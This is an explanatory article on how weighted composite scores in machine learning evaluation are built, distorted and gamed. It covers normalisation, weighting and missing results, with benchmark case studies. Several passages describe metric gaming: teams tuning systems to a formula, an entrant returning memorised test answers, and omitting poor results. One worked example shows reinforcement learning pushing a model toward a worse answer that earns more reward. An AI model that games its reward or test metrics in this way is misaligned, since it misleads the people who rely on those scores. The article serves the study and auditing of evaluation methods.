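# Weighted composite scores in machine learning evaluation: how they fail, how they are gamed, and how to audit them

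## What a composite score is and how it goes wrong

A composite score is one number calculated from several measures using a fixed formula. Machine learning evaluations often use composite scores because people have to choose between models that usually differ in more than one respect. For example, one model may be accurate but slow, while another does well on common cases and badly on rare ones. Statisticians have long built such indices to compare countries, and the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) cites a review that covered more than 160 of them.

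The usual formula is a weighted sum:

S = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + ... + wn·xn

Each x is a component, meaning one of the measures that enter the score. Each w is a nominal weight, the weight as it stands in the formula. Weights usually add up to 1. Take two invented programs that examine photographs of skin for melanoma:

| | Accuracy | Share of melanomas found | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 5 |
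| Program B | 0.86 | 0.70 | 17 |

The last column is in seconds, and fewer is better, so it cannot go into the sum as it stands. Normalisation converts components to a common scale before the formula combines them. Suppose the designer counts 0 seconds as 1 and 20 seconds as 0. Program A then gets 0.75 for speed and program B gets 0.15. With nominal weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the scores are:

A: 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.72

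B: 0.5 × 0.86 + 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.67

Program A wins even though it misses six in ten melanomas. Its lead of 0.05 is the sum of 0.02 from accuracy, −0.09 from melanomas found, and 0.12 from speed. Speed has the smallest nominal weight, but it is the dominant component here and decides the result. Its effective weight (its actual share of the differences between systems) is well above 0.2.

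A wins through compensation, in which a high value on one component makes up for a low value on another. A weighted sum always allows this, at a rate fixed by the weights. Here, saving three seconds per image exactly offsets missing ten more melanomas in every hundred. A designer could easily choose weights of 0.3 and 0.2 without noticing that tradeoff.

The result also depends on choices that seem minor. If the speed scale runs to 40 seconds instead of 20, program A scores 0.745 and program B 0.755, which reverses their order. The aggregation rule, or how the formula combines the components, matters too. Multiplying the components, or requiring every program to find at least 60% of melanomas, changes how far strength in one component can make up for weakness in another.

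### Why people want one number

Most of the demand for composite scores comes from decisions that have to end in a single choice, such as picking the winner of a competition. Pavão, in *How to judge a competition*, treats every measure, dataset or repeated trial as a "judge", and gives an example with three candidates and four judges. The first three judges each put a different candidate on top, and the fourth scores all three alike. The result depends on the rule the organiser picks. Averaging the scores puts candidate 1 ahead, with 0.625 against 0.6 for each of the others, while averaging the ranks leaves all three tied. Relying on one judge doesn't help either, because chance then decides whose opinion counts. Pavão calls this a "random dictator".

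Training software has to make a similar choice automatically. It saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at successive stages of a training run and must label one as the best. The object-detection software described in Ultralytics' *Customizing Trainer* chooses by "fitness", a weighted sum of four measures. The formula can combine all four, but the default weights are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so only the last measure counts. That measure is an average precision taken over increasingly strict tests of how well the predicted boxes fit the objects.

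*Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification* (2026) ranks candidate models by eight equally weighted measures, with the stated aim of not privileging accuracy over reliability. But only three are classification measures. The other five measure reliability or loss, so equal weighting gives the reliability side five eighths of the nominal weight.

Companies that test changes on live users have a related problem. A new search page may bring in more advertising revenue but make people take longer to find what they came for, and the company must decide whether to release it. *Introduction and Motivation*, a textbook chapter on such experiments, recommends using a single metric for such decisions, possibly a weighted combination of the objectives. Deciding whether to release a new version of a model is much the same problem.

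The strongest case for a single number is perhaps in training, because the standard methods work by raising or lowering one quantity. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, human raters compare a language model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences as a numerical reward, and training then makes high-reward outputs more likely. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, points out that this reward is often a weighted sum of several criteria, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. Strong training on one set of weights concentrates the model on outputs that are best under those weights, which makes it less useful to anyone who would have weighed the criteria differently.

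The OECD handbook describes a long dispute between "aggregators", who think a single score can capture something real and will get attention, and "non-aggregators", who would stop at a good set of separate indicators because they find the weights arbitrary. The non-aggregators are right about the weights, but stopping at separate indicators may not avoid the problem. A hospital that looks at the table above and buys program B has also traded speed against melanomas, and its choice is harder to criticise because it hasn't written down how much of one it accepted for the other.

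### What gets lost

Most obviously, a composite may disguise serious failings in some dimensions, as the OECD handbook puts it, and it does so for program A. It can also hide strengths. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2026) studied TabArena, a leaderboard that compares 27 models for tabular data on 51 datasets. The components are results on different datasets, and the leaderboard summarises them in five ways, including average rank and Elo, a rating used in chess.

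They added an imaginary model that comes sixth on every dataset. It can top the leaderboard under both Elo and average rank, because every real model does badly on some datasets. They also tried an imaginary model that always comes either first or last. Even when it is first on more than half of the datasets, it misses the top ten under four of the five summaries. Real models show a milder form of this effect. RealMLP led the leaderboard when TabArena first appeared because it avoided bad results, but Tschalzev and colleagues found it level with the best model on only two of the 51 datasets.

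Whether this is a fault depends on what the score is used for. As Tschalzev and colleagues say, someone who needs a safe default for unknown data should want the steady sixth place, but someone with one particular dataset should not. In *BenchScope* (2026), the language model that leads an equally weighted composite of six benchmarks places only 441st out of 4,576 on one of them, the mathematics test MATH.

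A composite score can also hide how well a method performs in absolute terms. *MRFlow* (2026), which predicts how cells respond to interventions, normalises its four measures within each benchmark. The resulting score only compares a method with the others in the same table, so one method would lead even if all of them were poor. *MRFlow* therefore also reports the raw measurements and treats the composite as a summary only. *PhysicsBench* (2026), a leaderboard for engineering models, likewise uses its score for choosing a model and the raw metrics for judging how good that model is in physical units. It also warns that a plain average counts the same information twice when two metrics are correlated.

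### Untuned systems and tuned ones

Both programs in the melanoma example existed before the formula did, so nobody gamed the score. It was misleading because of how the weights interacted with the spread of the data. Anyone can inspect this kind of failure because all the numbers are available. They can split the gap between two systems' scores into the contribution of each component, or change a weight and see which system scores higher.

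Now suppose that program B's developers learn the formula and shrink their model until it takes 5 seconds per image instead of 17. Accuracy stays at 0.86, but the share of melanomas found drops from 0.70 to 0.50. The faster speed adds 0.12 to the score and the lower detection rate subtracts 0.06, which raises the total from 0.67 to 0.73. Program B now ranks above program A, even though it misses 20 more melanomas in every 100 than it did before.

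In this kind of failure, people change a system to raise its score, but progress towards the goal doesn't keep up. This failure is harder to see in advance because the systems that will expose it do not exist yet. A score may rank every current system sensibly and still reward a bad system that someone builds later. The risk depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how hard people train, search or select systems to raise the score. The boundary between the two failures is a bit blurred, because picking the best of ten thousand existing models applies some pressure even though nobody has changed the models.

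### Goodhart's law and its four variants

A composite score is normally a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal one cares about. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing on monetary policy in 1975, said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The damage ranges from slight to severe, depending on the statistical properties of the gap between the measure and the goal, so the popular version of the law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is too sweeping (quoted in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, 2024).

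It also treats several mechanisms as one. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) use the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between proxy and goal, and they distinguish four ways this can happen.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form. The proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for lucky noise. A team that keeps the best of 500 checkpoints by composite score will tend to keep one whose melanoma component was too high by chance on a small test set. If goal and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a system that scores two points above average is expected to be only one point above average on the goal. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, every inexact metric has this problem. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) add in *Embedded Agency*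 that a Bayesian estimate, which pulls extreme scores back towards typical values, removes the predictable overestimate. It usually doesn't lead to a better choice of system, because it adds no new information.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes systems into a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Among programs that take 5 to 20 seconds per image, speed may well be a sign of good engineering, but a program would get the highest possible speed score by returning an answer without processing the image.

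Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises a proxy that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates this with answer length. If a composite score for chatbots rewards long answers because informative answers have tended to be long, padding will raise the score without making the answers more informative.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. An entrant who knows the formula can submit a program that recognises the test photographs and returns stored answers, which raises accuracy, the number of melanomas found and speed. This is probably what most people mean by gaming a metric. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* excludes this case from its experiments, on the ground that the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate their proxy, and warns that its results might no longer hold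 once models can.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the variants tend to appear in a rough order as optimisation gets stronger, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. If that is right, a score's good record under light optimisation is weak evidence that it will stay reliable under heavy optimisation.

### Three options and a reward

Gans makes the point about light and heavy use precise with a small numerical example. A language model can give three answers to a prompt. The reward is 0.6 times an answer's true quality plus 0.4 times a spurious feature that raters happened to like but that has no bearing on quality.

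| | Usual share of answers | True quality | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Option 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Option 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The worst answer, option 3, has the highest reward. Hardly anyone would notice this before training, because the model rarely gives that answer, and across its usual answers the correlation between reward and quality is about 0.88, which most designers would be pleased with.

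Training then shifts the shares. In the formula that Gans uses, each option's new share is proportional to its old share times exp(reward/λ), where a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. Working this through for several values of λ gives the following:

| λ | Share of option 3 | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
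| 0.05 | 5% | 0.613 | 0.857 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Towards 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first, training eliminates the mediocre option 2, and quality rises from 0.743 to 0.857. After that, the model can gain reward only by replacing option 1 with option 3, and quality falls to 0.4. The reward rises in every row, so a developer who watches only the reward sees steady improvement. This looks most like the extremal variant, because the failure occurs in a region that the untrained model seldom reaches.

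If the weight on true quality were slightly higher, above roughly 0.615 instead of 0.6, option 1 would have the highest reward and strong optimisation would end at a quality of 0.9. But finding that threshold requires measuring quality separately from the reward, on answers that the model almost never gives before training.

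## Putting the components on a common scale

In the melanoma example, stretching the speed scale from 20 seconds to 40 was enough to reverse the ranking. This happens because most normalisations have the same form:

normalised value = (x − zero point) / width

Suppose a component x is rescaled by subtracting a zero point and dividing by a width. If its nominal weight is w, one extra unit of x adds w/width to the composite, so doubling the width shrinks the gaps between systems on that component as much as halving the weight would. Moving the zero point adds the same amount to every system's score, so it cannot change the order in a weighted sum. Choosing the width therefore changes a component's effective weight, even if the formula gives all components equal weights.

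The common methods differ mainly in where these two numbers come from. The only exception is the win rate, which ignores the size of the differences between scores.

| Method | Formula | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bounds | (x − L) / (U − L), with L and U set in advance | The designer knows a sensible worst and best value |
| Min-max over the entrants | (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest) | The worst and best entrants mark out the range that matters |
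| Z-score | (x − average) / standard deviation | One standard deviation is worth the same on every component |
| Correction for chance | (x − c) / (1 − c), where c is the score from guessing | A system that knows nothing guesses at rate c |
| Ratio to a reference | x / r, where r is a human or baseline result | Zero means none of the quantity, and r is a fair yardstick |
| Win rate | Share of the other entrants that the system beats | Only order matters, and the field is a fair set of opponents |

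With fixed bounds, a system's score doesn't depend on who else enters, but it is hard to find bounds that suit the data. If accuracy is scaled from 0 to 100% and every serious entrant scores between 88% and 93%, the component uses a twentieth of its scale and nearly any other component will outweigh it. Min-max scaling fixes this by turning 88% into 0 and 93% into 1. However, those five points then count for as much as a 60-point spread on another test, even though they may be mostly noise. Z-scores also even out the spreads, though the OECD handbook notes that min-max scaling can inflate a narrow range more than z-scores do.

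On a four-choice test, guessing gives 25%, so correction for chance turns 25% into 0 and 62.5% into 50, and leaves 100% at 100. This stretches 75 raw points over a 100-point scale, so each raw point is worth 1.33. On a two-choice test each raw point is worth 2, so the correction also gives more weight to tests with fewer options. The correction assumes that a model that doesn't know the answer guesses evenly among all the options, which is only roughly true. A model that can rule out one obviously wrong option in four and guesses among the rest gets 33%, or 11 after the correction.

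Ratios depend on the raw scale having a true zero. The OECD handbook gives an example in which each country's temperature and humidity are divided by the leader's values. One country's index rises from one year to the next if temperature is measured in Celsius, but falls if it is measured in Fahrenheit. Test accuracy has a similar problem. If people score 80% on a four-choice test and a model scores 60%, the model is at 75% of human level, but a program that guesses at random scores about 25%, which is 31% of human level. Subtracting the 25% expected by chance from each score before dividing puts the model at 64% and the guesser at 0.

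The choice of baseline can also determine which system ranks first. Suppose one system scores 40 and 80 on two tests, and another scores 80 and 40. If we divide each score by the first system's score on the same test, the second system gets ratios of 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so it looks 25% better than the first. If we use the second system as the baseline instead, the first looks 25% better.

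*CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines a human reference with a z-score. It has AI agents take ten behavioural experiments through a web browser, as human volunteers do. For each accuracy measure, it calculates how many standard deviations the agent is above or below the human average, using the spread of human scores, then converts that into the share of a normal distribution lying below the agent. An agent that matches the average participant gets 0.5. At two standard deviations above average it gets 0.98, and at three 0.999, so extending an already large lead over people adds almost nothing to the score. The human figures are a rough reference because they come from earlier studies that used somewhat different versions of the experiments.

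### How a losing entrant can decide the winner

Let system A score 90 and 50 on two tests, and system B 80 and 62. With equal weights and fixed bounds of 0 and 100, B wins by 71 to 70, whoever else takes part. With min-max scaling over the entrants, the result depends on a third system, C:

| C's results | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 55 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| 85 and 10 | 0.885 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

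A's and B's scores are the same in both rows, and C comes last in both. In the first row, C's score of 40 widens the range on the first test to 50 points, so A's ten-point lead there is worth only 0.2, while B's lead on the second test is worth the full 1. In the second row, C's score of 10 widens the range on the second test instead, so B's twelve-point lead there is worth only 0.23, while A's lead on the first test is worth the full 1.

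Z-scores and ranks also reverse the order. With ranks, B averages 1.5 and A averages 2 in the first case, while A averages 1.5 and B averages 2 in the second. These methods lack what Pavão calls "independence of irrelevant alternatives", the property that the order of two candidates depends only on how the judges rate those two. A plain average of raw scores has this property, but normalising over the entrants first removes it. Any team allowed to submit a second system can exploit this by submitting a deliberately poor one.

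The simplest remedy is to take the bounds from a reference group of systems, publish them, and keep them fixed. A later system may then score above 1, but that is better than recalculating every other system's score whenever one sets a new record.

### Direction, ceilings and outliers

When lower values of a component are better, the designer has to reverse its scale, and there is more than one way to do it. For running times of 5, 10 and 20 seconds, subtracting each time from a 20-second limit and dividing by 20 gives 0.75, 0.50 and 0. Dividing the best time by each time gives 1, 0.50 and 0.25. The first method makes the step from 20 seconds to 10 worth twice as much as the step from 10 to 5, and the second makes it worth half as much. Taking logarithms of the times first makes the two steps worth the same, because each halves the time. The right formula depends on how much a second matters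 to the user, which the designer ought to know before choosing one.

For some measures, neither a higher nor a lower value is always better. An earlier version of CogArena scored agents on how often they stayed in a foraging experiment, where staying helps only up to a point. Agents stayed on 96% of decisions and did better on this measure than on any other in that experiment. Fernandez and colleagues concluded that the scale was rewarding agents for staying too often, and removed the measure from the accuracy component.

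A component also stops distinguishing between systems when they all hit the same ceiling or floor. CogArena still includes two measures of how often an agent misses a deadline, but the researchers had switched the deadlines off, so every agent got the same value. With fixed bounds, such a component adds the same constant to every composite score, and its nominal weight has no effect on the ranking. Min-max and z-score scaling would require dividing by zero. These two methods are arguably more dangerous when scores are just short of the ceiling, where min-max turns a lowest score of 99.6% and a highest score of 99.8% into 0 and 1.

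Under min-max scaling, an outlier squeezes the other scores together. If four programs take 5, 6, 7 and 8 seconds and a fifth takes 100, the first four score within about 0.03 of one another, so speed hardly affects how they compare in the composite. The OECD handbook advises dealing with outliers before normalising, and describes an environmental index that sets any value beyond the 2.5th or 97.5th percentile to that percentile. This works for an index of many countries, but with ten entrants the 2.5th percentile is close to the worst result, so the adjustment achieves little.

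Ranks are immune to outliers, but switching to them can change the winner. In *How to Exploit Weaknesses in Biomedical Challenge Design and Organization* (2018), Reinke, Eisenmann and colleagues re-ranked entries to contests in which programs outline structures in medical images. They compared averaging the raw values with ranking the programs on each image first, and they compared means with medians. With the Dice coefficient, a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1, the winner stayed the same in 67% of the experiments. With the Hausdorff distance, which measures the largest gap between the predicted and true outlines and has no upper limit, the winner stayed the same in 24%. A variant of the Hausdorff distance meant to be less sensitive to extremes raised this to only 31%. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* warns that a contest may pick its winner by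 chance if the organisers ignore this instability.

### Missing results

A system may lack a result because it crashed, ran out of time or was never tested. The organiser can count the missing result as zero, average the results that exist, or estimate the missing value from other data (imputation). The right choice depends on why the result is missing. According to the OECD handbook, dropping incomplete cases is safe only if the gaps are completely random. Dropping them is misleading if the gaps depend on the missing values themselves, as when people with high incomes decline to report them, and no statistical test can detect this dependence. Such gaps are probably common in machine learning, since systems tend to crash on hard tasks and developers have little reason to publish bad results.

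Reinke and colleagues measured how much a contestant could gain from such gaps. They took 445 entries to 50 tasks from 2015 and, for each entry in turn, deleted its results for images where its Dice coefficient was below 0.5. Of the 396 entries that had not won, 25% would have come first. In 8% of the tasks, every entrant could have won this way. When only the worst 5% of an entry's results were deleted, 11% of the losing entries would still have come first.

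The researchers used the correct answers to find the bad cases. A contestant could not do this, but the researchers argue that such poor outlines are easy to spot by eye. They did not show that anyone had cheated, but 17% of the entries lacked some results, and one lacked 73% of them. Only a third of the tasks at the conference they studied had a published rule that penalised missing results. *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, a companion study, found that 82% of tasks gave no information on how they handled missing results.

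Reinke and colleagues recommend giving a missing case the last rank or the worst possible value, such as 0 for the Dice coefficient. The Hausdorff distance has no worst possible value, so the organiser must use ranks or choose a limit. Practice seems to have moved in this direction. In 2021, *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* listed a rule for missing values among the standard elements of a ranking, and described an unfavourable value such as 0 as typical. A new count of how many contests have such a rule would be stronger evidence.

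CogArena counts a task as 0 if the agent returns no scores, because averaging over the rest would reward a model for abandoning tasks it does poorly on. In the published comparison of four models, every session returned something, so this rule never applied. The difficulty was sessions that broke off early. Half of the composite's nominal weight goes to "signatures", patterns that people reliably show in these experiments, and 83 of the 400 sessions had too little data to test any of them. The leaderboard gives those sessions 0 for signatures. Fernandez and colleagues also report averages over "measurable" sessions only, roughly those with enough data to test at least half of the signatures by weight:

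| Model | All sessions | Measurable sessions | Number measurable, out of 100 | Seven shared tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3-flash-preview | 58.6 | 58.7 | 96 | 53.2 |
| kimi-k2.5 | 44.2 | 50.7 | 76 | 48.7 |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 36.1 | 45.7 | 63 | 46.2 |
| qwen3-vl-235b-instruct | 26.4 | 48.3 | 41 | 43.4 |

Fernandez and colleagues write that ranks two to four depend on the convention. With their standard weights, however, kimi stays second and only the bottom two swap. Qwen reaches second only when the average excludes unmeasurable sessions and signatures get all the weight.

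The last column, calculated from their results for each task, gives equal weight to the seven tasks on which all four models had measurable sessions. Nano is again ahead of qwen, so qwen's rise to third place comes partly from the mix of tasks it completed. Differences of two or three points are small compared with the variation between sessions, so neither ranking of the bottom two is reliable.

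The convention matters even more for how good qwen looks. A program that presses random valid keys scores 31.3 because it always finishes. Qwen scores below that program when all sessions are counted, but far above it when only measurable sessions are. Most of the sessions that failed a completion check ended because the agent declared the experiment finished too early. Someone who wants an agent to do a job should count that against it, although the composite does so twice, once under completion and once through the zero for signatures. A psychologist studying whether the agent behaves like a person should not penalize it for stopping early, because missing data are not evidence that a pattern is absent.

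Imputation can benefit a developer who withholds a bad result from a ranking, because a model with nine good results will get a good estimate for the tenth. A single estimate also understates the uncertainty, so the OECD handbook suggests filling each gap with several plausible values to see how much the overall result changes.

### HELM and the Open LLM Leaderboard

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) introduced HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) in November 2022 to measure accuracy, calibration, toxicity, efficiency and more across many tasks (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023, *HELM Lite*). These measures have no common unit, so HELM's early leaderboards used a mean win rate. For each test, they took the share of other models that a model beat, then averaged the shares over the tests.

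Under this rule, a win by 0.1 points counts as much as a win by 30, and a model's score depends on which other models are included. In the example with A, B and C, the mean win rates are 0.50 for A and 0.75 for B with the first version of C, and 0.75 for A and 0.50 for B with the second. Later HELM leaderboards used average scores, which don't change when another model is added. For instance, Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) gives its best open-weights model a mean of 0.786. HELM went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

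*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) still uses head-to-head comparison, combining public results on 452 benchmarks through Elo ratings so that no raw score needs rescaling. Hudson then converts the ratings to a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and they can change as new models are added. A model with no result on a benchmark has no matches there, which Hudson describes as neither a reward nor a penalty. That is true only if missing results are unrelated to performance. Many of the public results come from the models' developers, and Hudson acknowledges that these may be selective.

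The Open LLM Leaderboard, run by the AI model-hosting company Hugging Face, averaged raw scores in its first version. The second version, launched in 2024, used the formula in the table above to correct scores on six benchmarks for chance before averaging them. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* sets the floor at 25% for GPQA, a four-choice science test, and at 0 for tests where the model writes its own answer. If parts of a benchmark have different numbers of options, the leaderboard corrects each part separately before averaging them. On the reasoning test MuSR, 70% on a two-choice part and 60% on a three-choice part both become 40.

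Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* acknowledges that correcting scores for guessing in effect changes the weights. The correction also changed which tests looked hardest. By raw averages, they were MATH and MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with ten options per question. After the correction, they were MATH and GPQA, a test on which most models scored close to chance.

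The leaderboard also turned any score below chance into 0, and this could decide a ranking on its own. In an example from Hugging Face's announcement, model A scores 0 on a written test and 52 on a two-choice test, and model B scores 10 and 40. The raw averages are 26 and 25. After the correction for chance, A has 0 and 4, an average of 2. B has 10 and −20, an average of −5, but replacing the −20 with 0 raises B's average to 5 and puts it first. Hugging Face reasons that 40 is just an unlucky guess, which is plausible on a short test but much less so on one with a thousand questions. The rule also inflates the average score of a model that only guesses, because it raises below-chance results to 0 and leaves above-chance results unchanged. On 100 two-choice questions, such a model would average about 4 points instead of 0.

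Hugging Face has since retired the leaderboard. Its *Leaderboards and Evaluations* lists community-run leaderboards and separate benchmark results on each model's page, and its *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* describes rankings for individual benchmark datasets. The company is now in effect a non-aggregator, so users who want a single number must choose their own scale and weights.

### Choosing a method

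Fixed bounds are usually the best starting point for a benchmark that will keep receiving new systems, because old scores remain valid. Z-scores with a frozen average and standard deviation also keep old scores valid, and they suit measures with no natural limits, such as an error in metres.

Min-max scaling over the entrants is defensible when the list of candidates is final and nobody will quote the scores later. Even then, it is worth recalculating without the weakest candidate. Win rates and average ranks are easier to defend because they need no common unit and outliers cannot stretch them. Pavão reports that average rank did well in empirical comparisons of stability and of how well results carried over to new tasks. However, with both methods, a narrow win over a rival counts as much as a wide one.

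Correcting multiple-choice scores for chance has few drawbacks if the designer keeps negative values and checks how the correction changes the weights. A ratio of model to human performance is easy to understand, but both scores need the same correction first, and the human score has to come from people who took the same test.

A missing result should count as zero by default when the system failed or its developer gives no reason for the gap. If the organiser's own equipment failed, the fair course is to rerun the test or drop it for everyone. Imputation is most useful for checking how much the gaps could affect the scores. Organisers should publish their rule before the results come in and print the number of missing results next to each score.

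## Setting the weights and checking what they do

In a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights determines how much gain on one component makes up for a loss on another. In the melanoma example, each three seconds a program saved made up for missing ten more melanomas in every hundred.

Most people who set weights are thinking about how important each component is, but the formula uses the weights as exchange rates between components. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) describes a common procedure called budget allocation, in which each expert divides 100 tokens among the components, giving more to those that seem more important.

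Asking about trades directly is safer. Suppose doctors would wait up to ten seconds longer per image if the program found one more melanoma in every hundred. One second is then worth 0.001 of the melanoma share. The speed scale covers 20 seconds, so the weight for speed should be 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 times the weight for melanomas. In the original formula, the weights were 0.2 and 0.3, a ratio of two thirds. An expert with 100 tokens would probably never arrive at a ratio of one to fifty, because speed feels more important than that.

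### Equal, expert and statistical weights

*Step 5*, a set of training slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sorts the usual weighting methods into equal weights, weights based on expert or public opinion, and weights derived from statistics. It notes that there is no "one-size-fits-all" solution.

Equal weights are the easiest to explain, and nobody can accuse the designer of tuning them to favour a particular system. But the weight of each theme then depends on how many measures it has, so a theme with six gets six times the weight of a theme with one. *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 language models use software tools to answer 800 financial questions. Its overall score is the plain average of nine metrics. A program computes three of them, such as whether the model picked the right tools, and another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6,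 judges the other six on a five-point scale. The judge's grades therefore carry two thirds of the weight, even though the formula contains no explicit weights.

This hardly affects the order of the models. If the computed metrics and the judge's grades each count for half, only the models in eighth and ninth place swap. An error shared by all six grades is a greater danger. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is also one of the models being ranked, and it finishes second, 0.013 ahead of GPT-5.4. A bias of a tenth of a point in its favor on each of the six grades would account for that gap. If only one of the nine metrics were judged, the same bias would add only 0.002 to its score.

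Expert weights let a designer state openly that one component matters more than another. *Transforming User-Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators with an Integrated LLM-AHP System* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) describes how the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) derives these weights from pairwise comparisons. For each pair of components, the expert states how many times more important one is than the other. The answers fill a square matrix, and the weights are its principal eigenvector, rescaled to add up to 1.

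Suppose a dermatologist considers melanomas found three times as important as accuracy and five times as important as speed, and accuracy twice as important as speed:

| | Melanomas found | Accuracy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
| Speed | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 |

The resulting weights are about 0.65, 0.23 and 0.12. With these weights, program B scores 0.67 and program A scores 0.56, whereas the original formula ranked A first. The answers are slightly inconsistent, because three times and five times imply that accuracy is 1.67 times as important as speed, not twice. The consistency ratio compares this inconsistency with that of randomly filled matrices. Here the ratio is about 0.003, far below the usual limit of 0.1.

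A good consistency ratio shows only that the expert's answers agree with one another. Another dermatologist could be equally consistent and arrive at different weights. AHP also relies on experts' judgments of importance, so it has the same weakness as budget allocation. Conjoint analysis, which JRC lists among the opinion-based methods, gets closer to the exchange rate because it derives weights from choices between whole alternatives.

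Statistical methods derive the weights from the data. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces correlated components with new variables, each a weighted sum of the old ones, and the first captures as much of the variance as possible. A designer can use the weights in that first variable, or combine several of the new variables according to the share of variance each explains. *Weights*, an online chapter on index construction, argues that this reduces the risk of subjective bias. CRITIC multiplies each component's standard deviation by the sum of (1 − r) over the other components, where r is the correlation with each. It then divides each product by the sum of all the products, so that the weights add up to 1. A component gets a high weight if it varies a lot and has low or negative correlations with the others.

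PCA and CRITIC can give opposite answers. If two accuracy tests have a correlation of 0.8, a third component is uncorrelated with both, and all three have the same spread, the first principal component gives the accuracy tests 50% each and the third component nothing. CRITIC gives them 27% each and the third component 45%. Spreads and correlations alone can't show whether the third component is a safety test, which PCA would drop from the score, or pure noise, which CRITIC would weight most heavily.

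The *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses CRITIC to weight the three components of a score that rates 158 language model benchmarks: how well a benchmark separates models, how much room for improvement it leaves, and how widely it is reported for capable models. The weights are nearly equal, at 32.63%, 35.74% and 31.63%. Zhu and colleagues found that CRITIC gave more stable rankings than equal weights when they added noise or removed models. However, the weights also depend on how the designer prepares the data. The index treats a gap between two models as noise if it falls below a threshold. When Zhu and colleagues raised that threshold from 1.5% to 5% of the score range, the weight for separating models rose from 31.7% to 39.1%.

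Paruolo and colleagues object that PCA picks weights for their effect on variance, so the weights do not express what the index is supposed to value. They note that a well-known index of product market regulation was switched from PCA to a simpler method. The same objection applies to CRITIC. It is weaker when the weights come from an outside measure of the goal, as in Bang and colleagues' version of AHP. They use a signal such as readers' votes to split texts into good and poor ones, then measure how much the distribution of a language model's grades on each criterion differs between the two groups. They fill the AHP matrix with these differences instead of expert opinions. This makes the matrix consistent by construction, so a low consistency ratio is no evidence in its favour. But evaluators can at least test the weights against the signal on new texts, which is impossible without an outside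 signal.

In most cases, a reasonable starting point is to give equal weight to each theme rather than to each individual measure. Evaluators can then correct the weights by asking which trade-offs are acceptable.

### What the weights do to a ranking

Effective weight, the share of the differences between systems that a component accounts for, has a standard formula:

variance share of component i = w_i × Cov(x_i, S) / Var(S)

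Var(S) is the variance of the composite across the systems, and Cov(x_i, S) measures how much the component and the composite vary together. The shares add up to one because the composite is the sum of its weighted components. With only two systems, the formula gives each component's share of the gap between their composite scores. For programs A and B, the shares are 40% for accuracy, −180% for melanomas found and 240% for speed.

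Applied to the published FinTrace results, the formula gives these shares:

| | Nominal weight | Variance share |
|---|---|---|
| Six grades from the judge | 67% | 80% |
| Choice of tools | 11% | 21% |
| Absence of repeated calls | 11% | 1% |
| Economy of steps | 11% | −1% |

Economy of steps has a slightly negative share because some of the weakest models do very well on it. Qwen-3.5-9B comes last overall but gets a perfect 1.000 for both economy of steps and absence of repeated calls, compared with 0.109 for choosing tools. Cao and colleagues conclude that such models look efficient because they call very few tools, or the wrong ones.

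Paruolo and colleagues dislike negative shares, since a negative number cannot be a portion of the variance. They prefer Karl Pearson's correlation ratio, which is the fraction by which the variance of the composite would fall, on average, if one component were held fixed:

correlation ratio of component i = Var(E[S | x_i]) / Var(S)

E[S | x_i] is the average composite score among systems with a given value of x_i. If that average changes linearly with x_i, the ratio equals the squared correlation between the component and the composite. Each ratio is never negative, but the ratios add up to more than one when components overlap.

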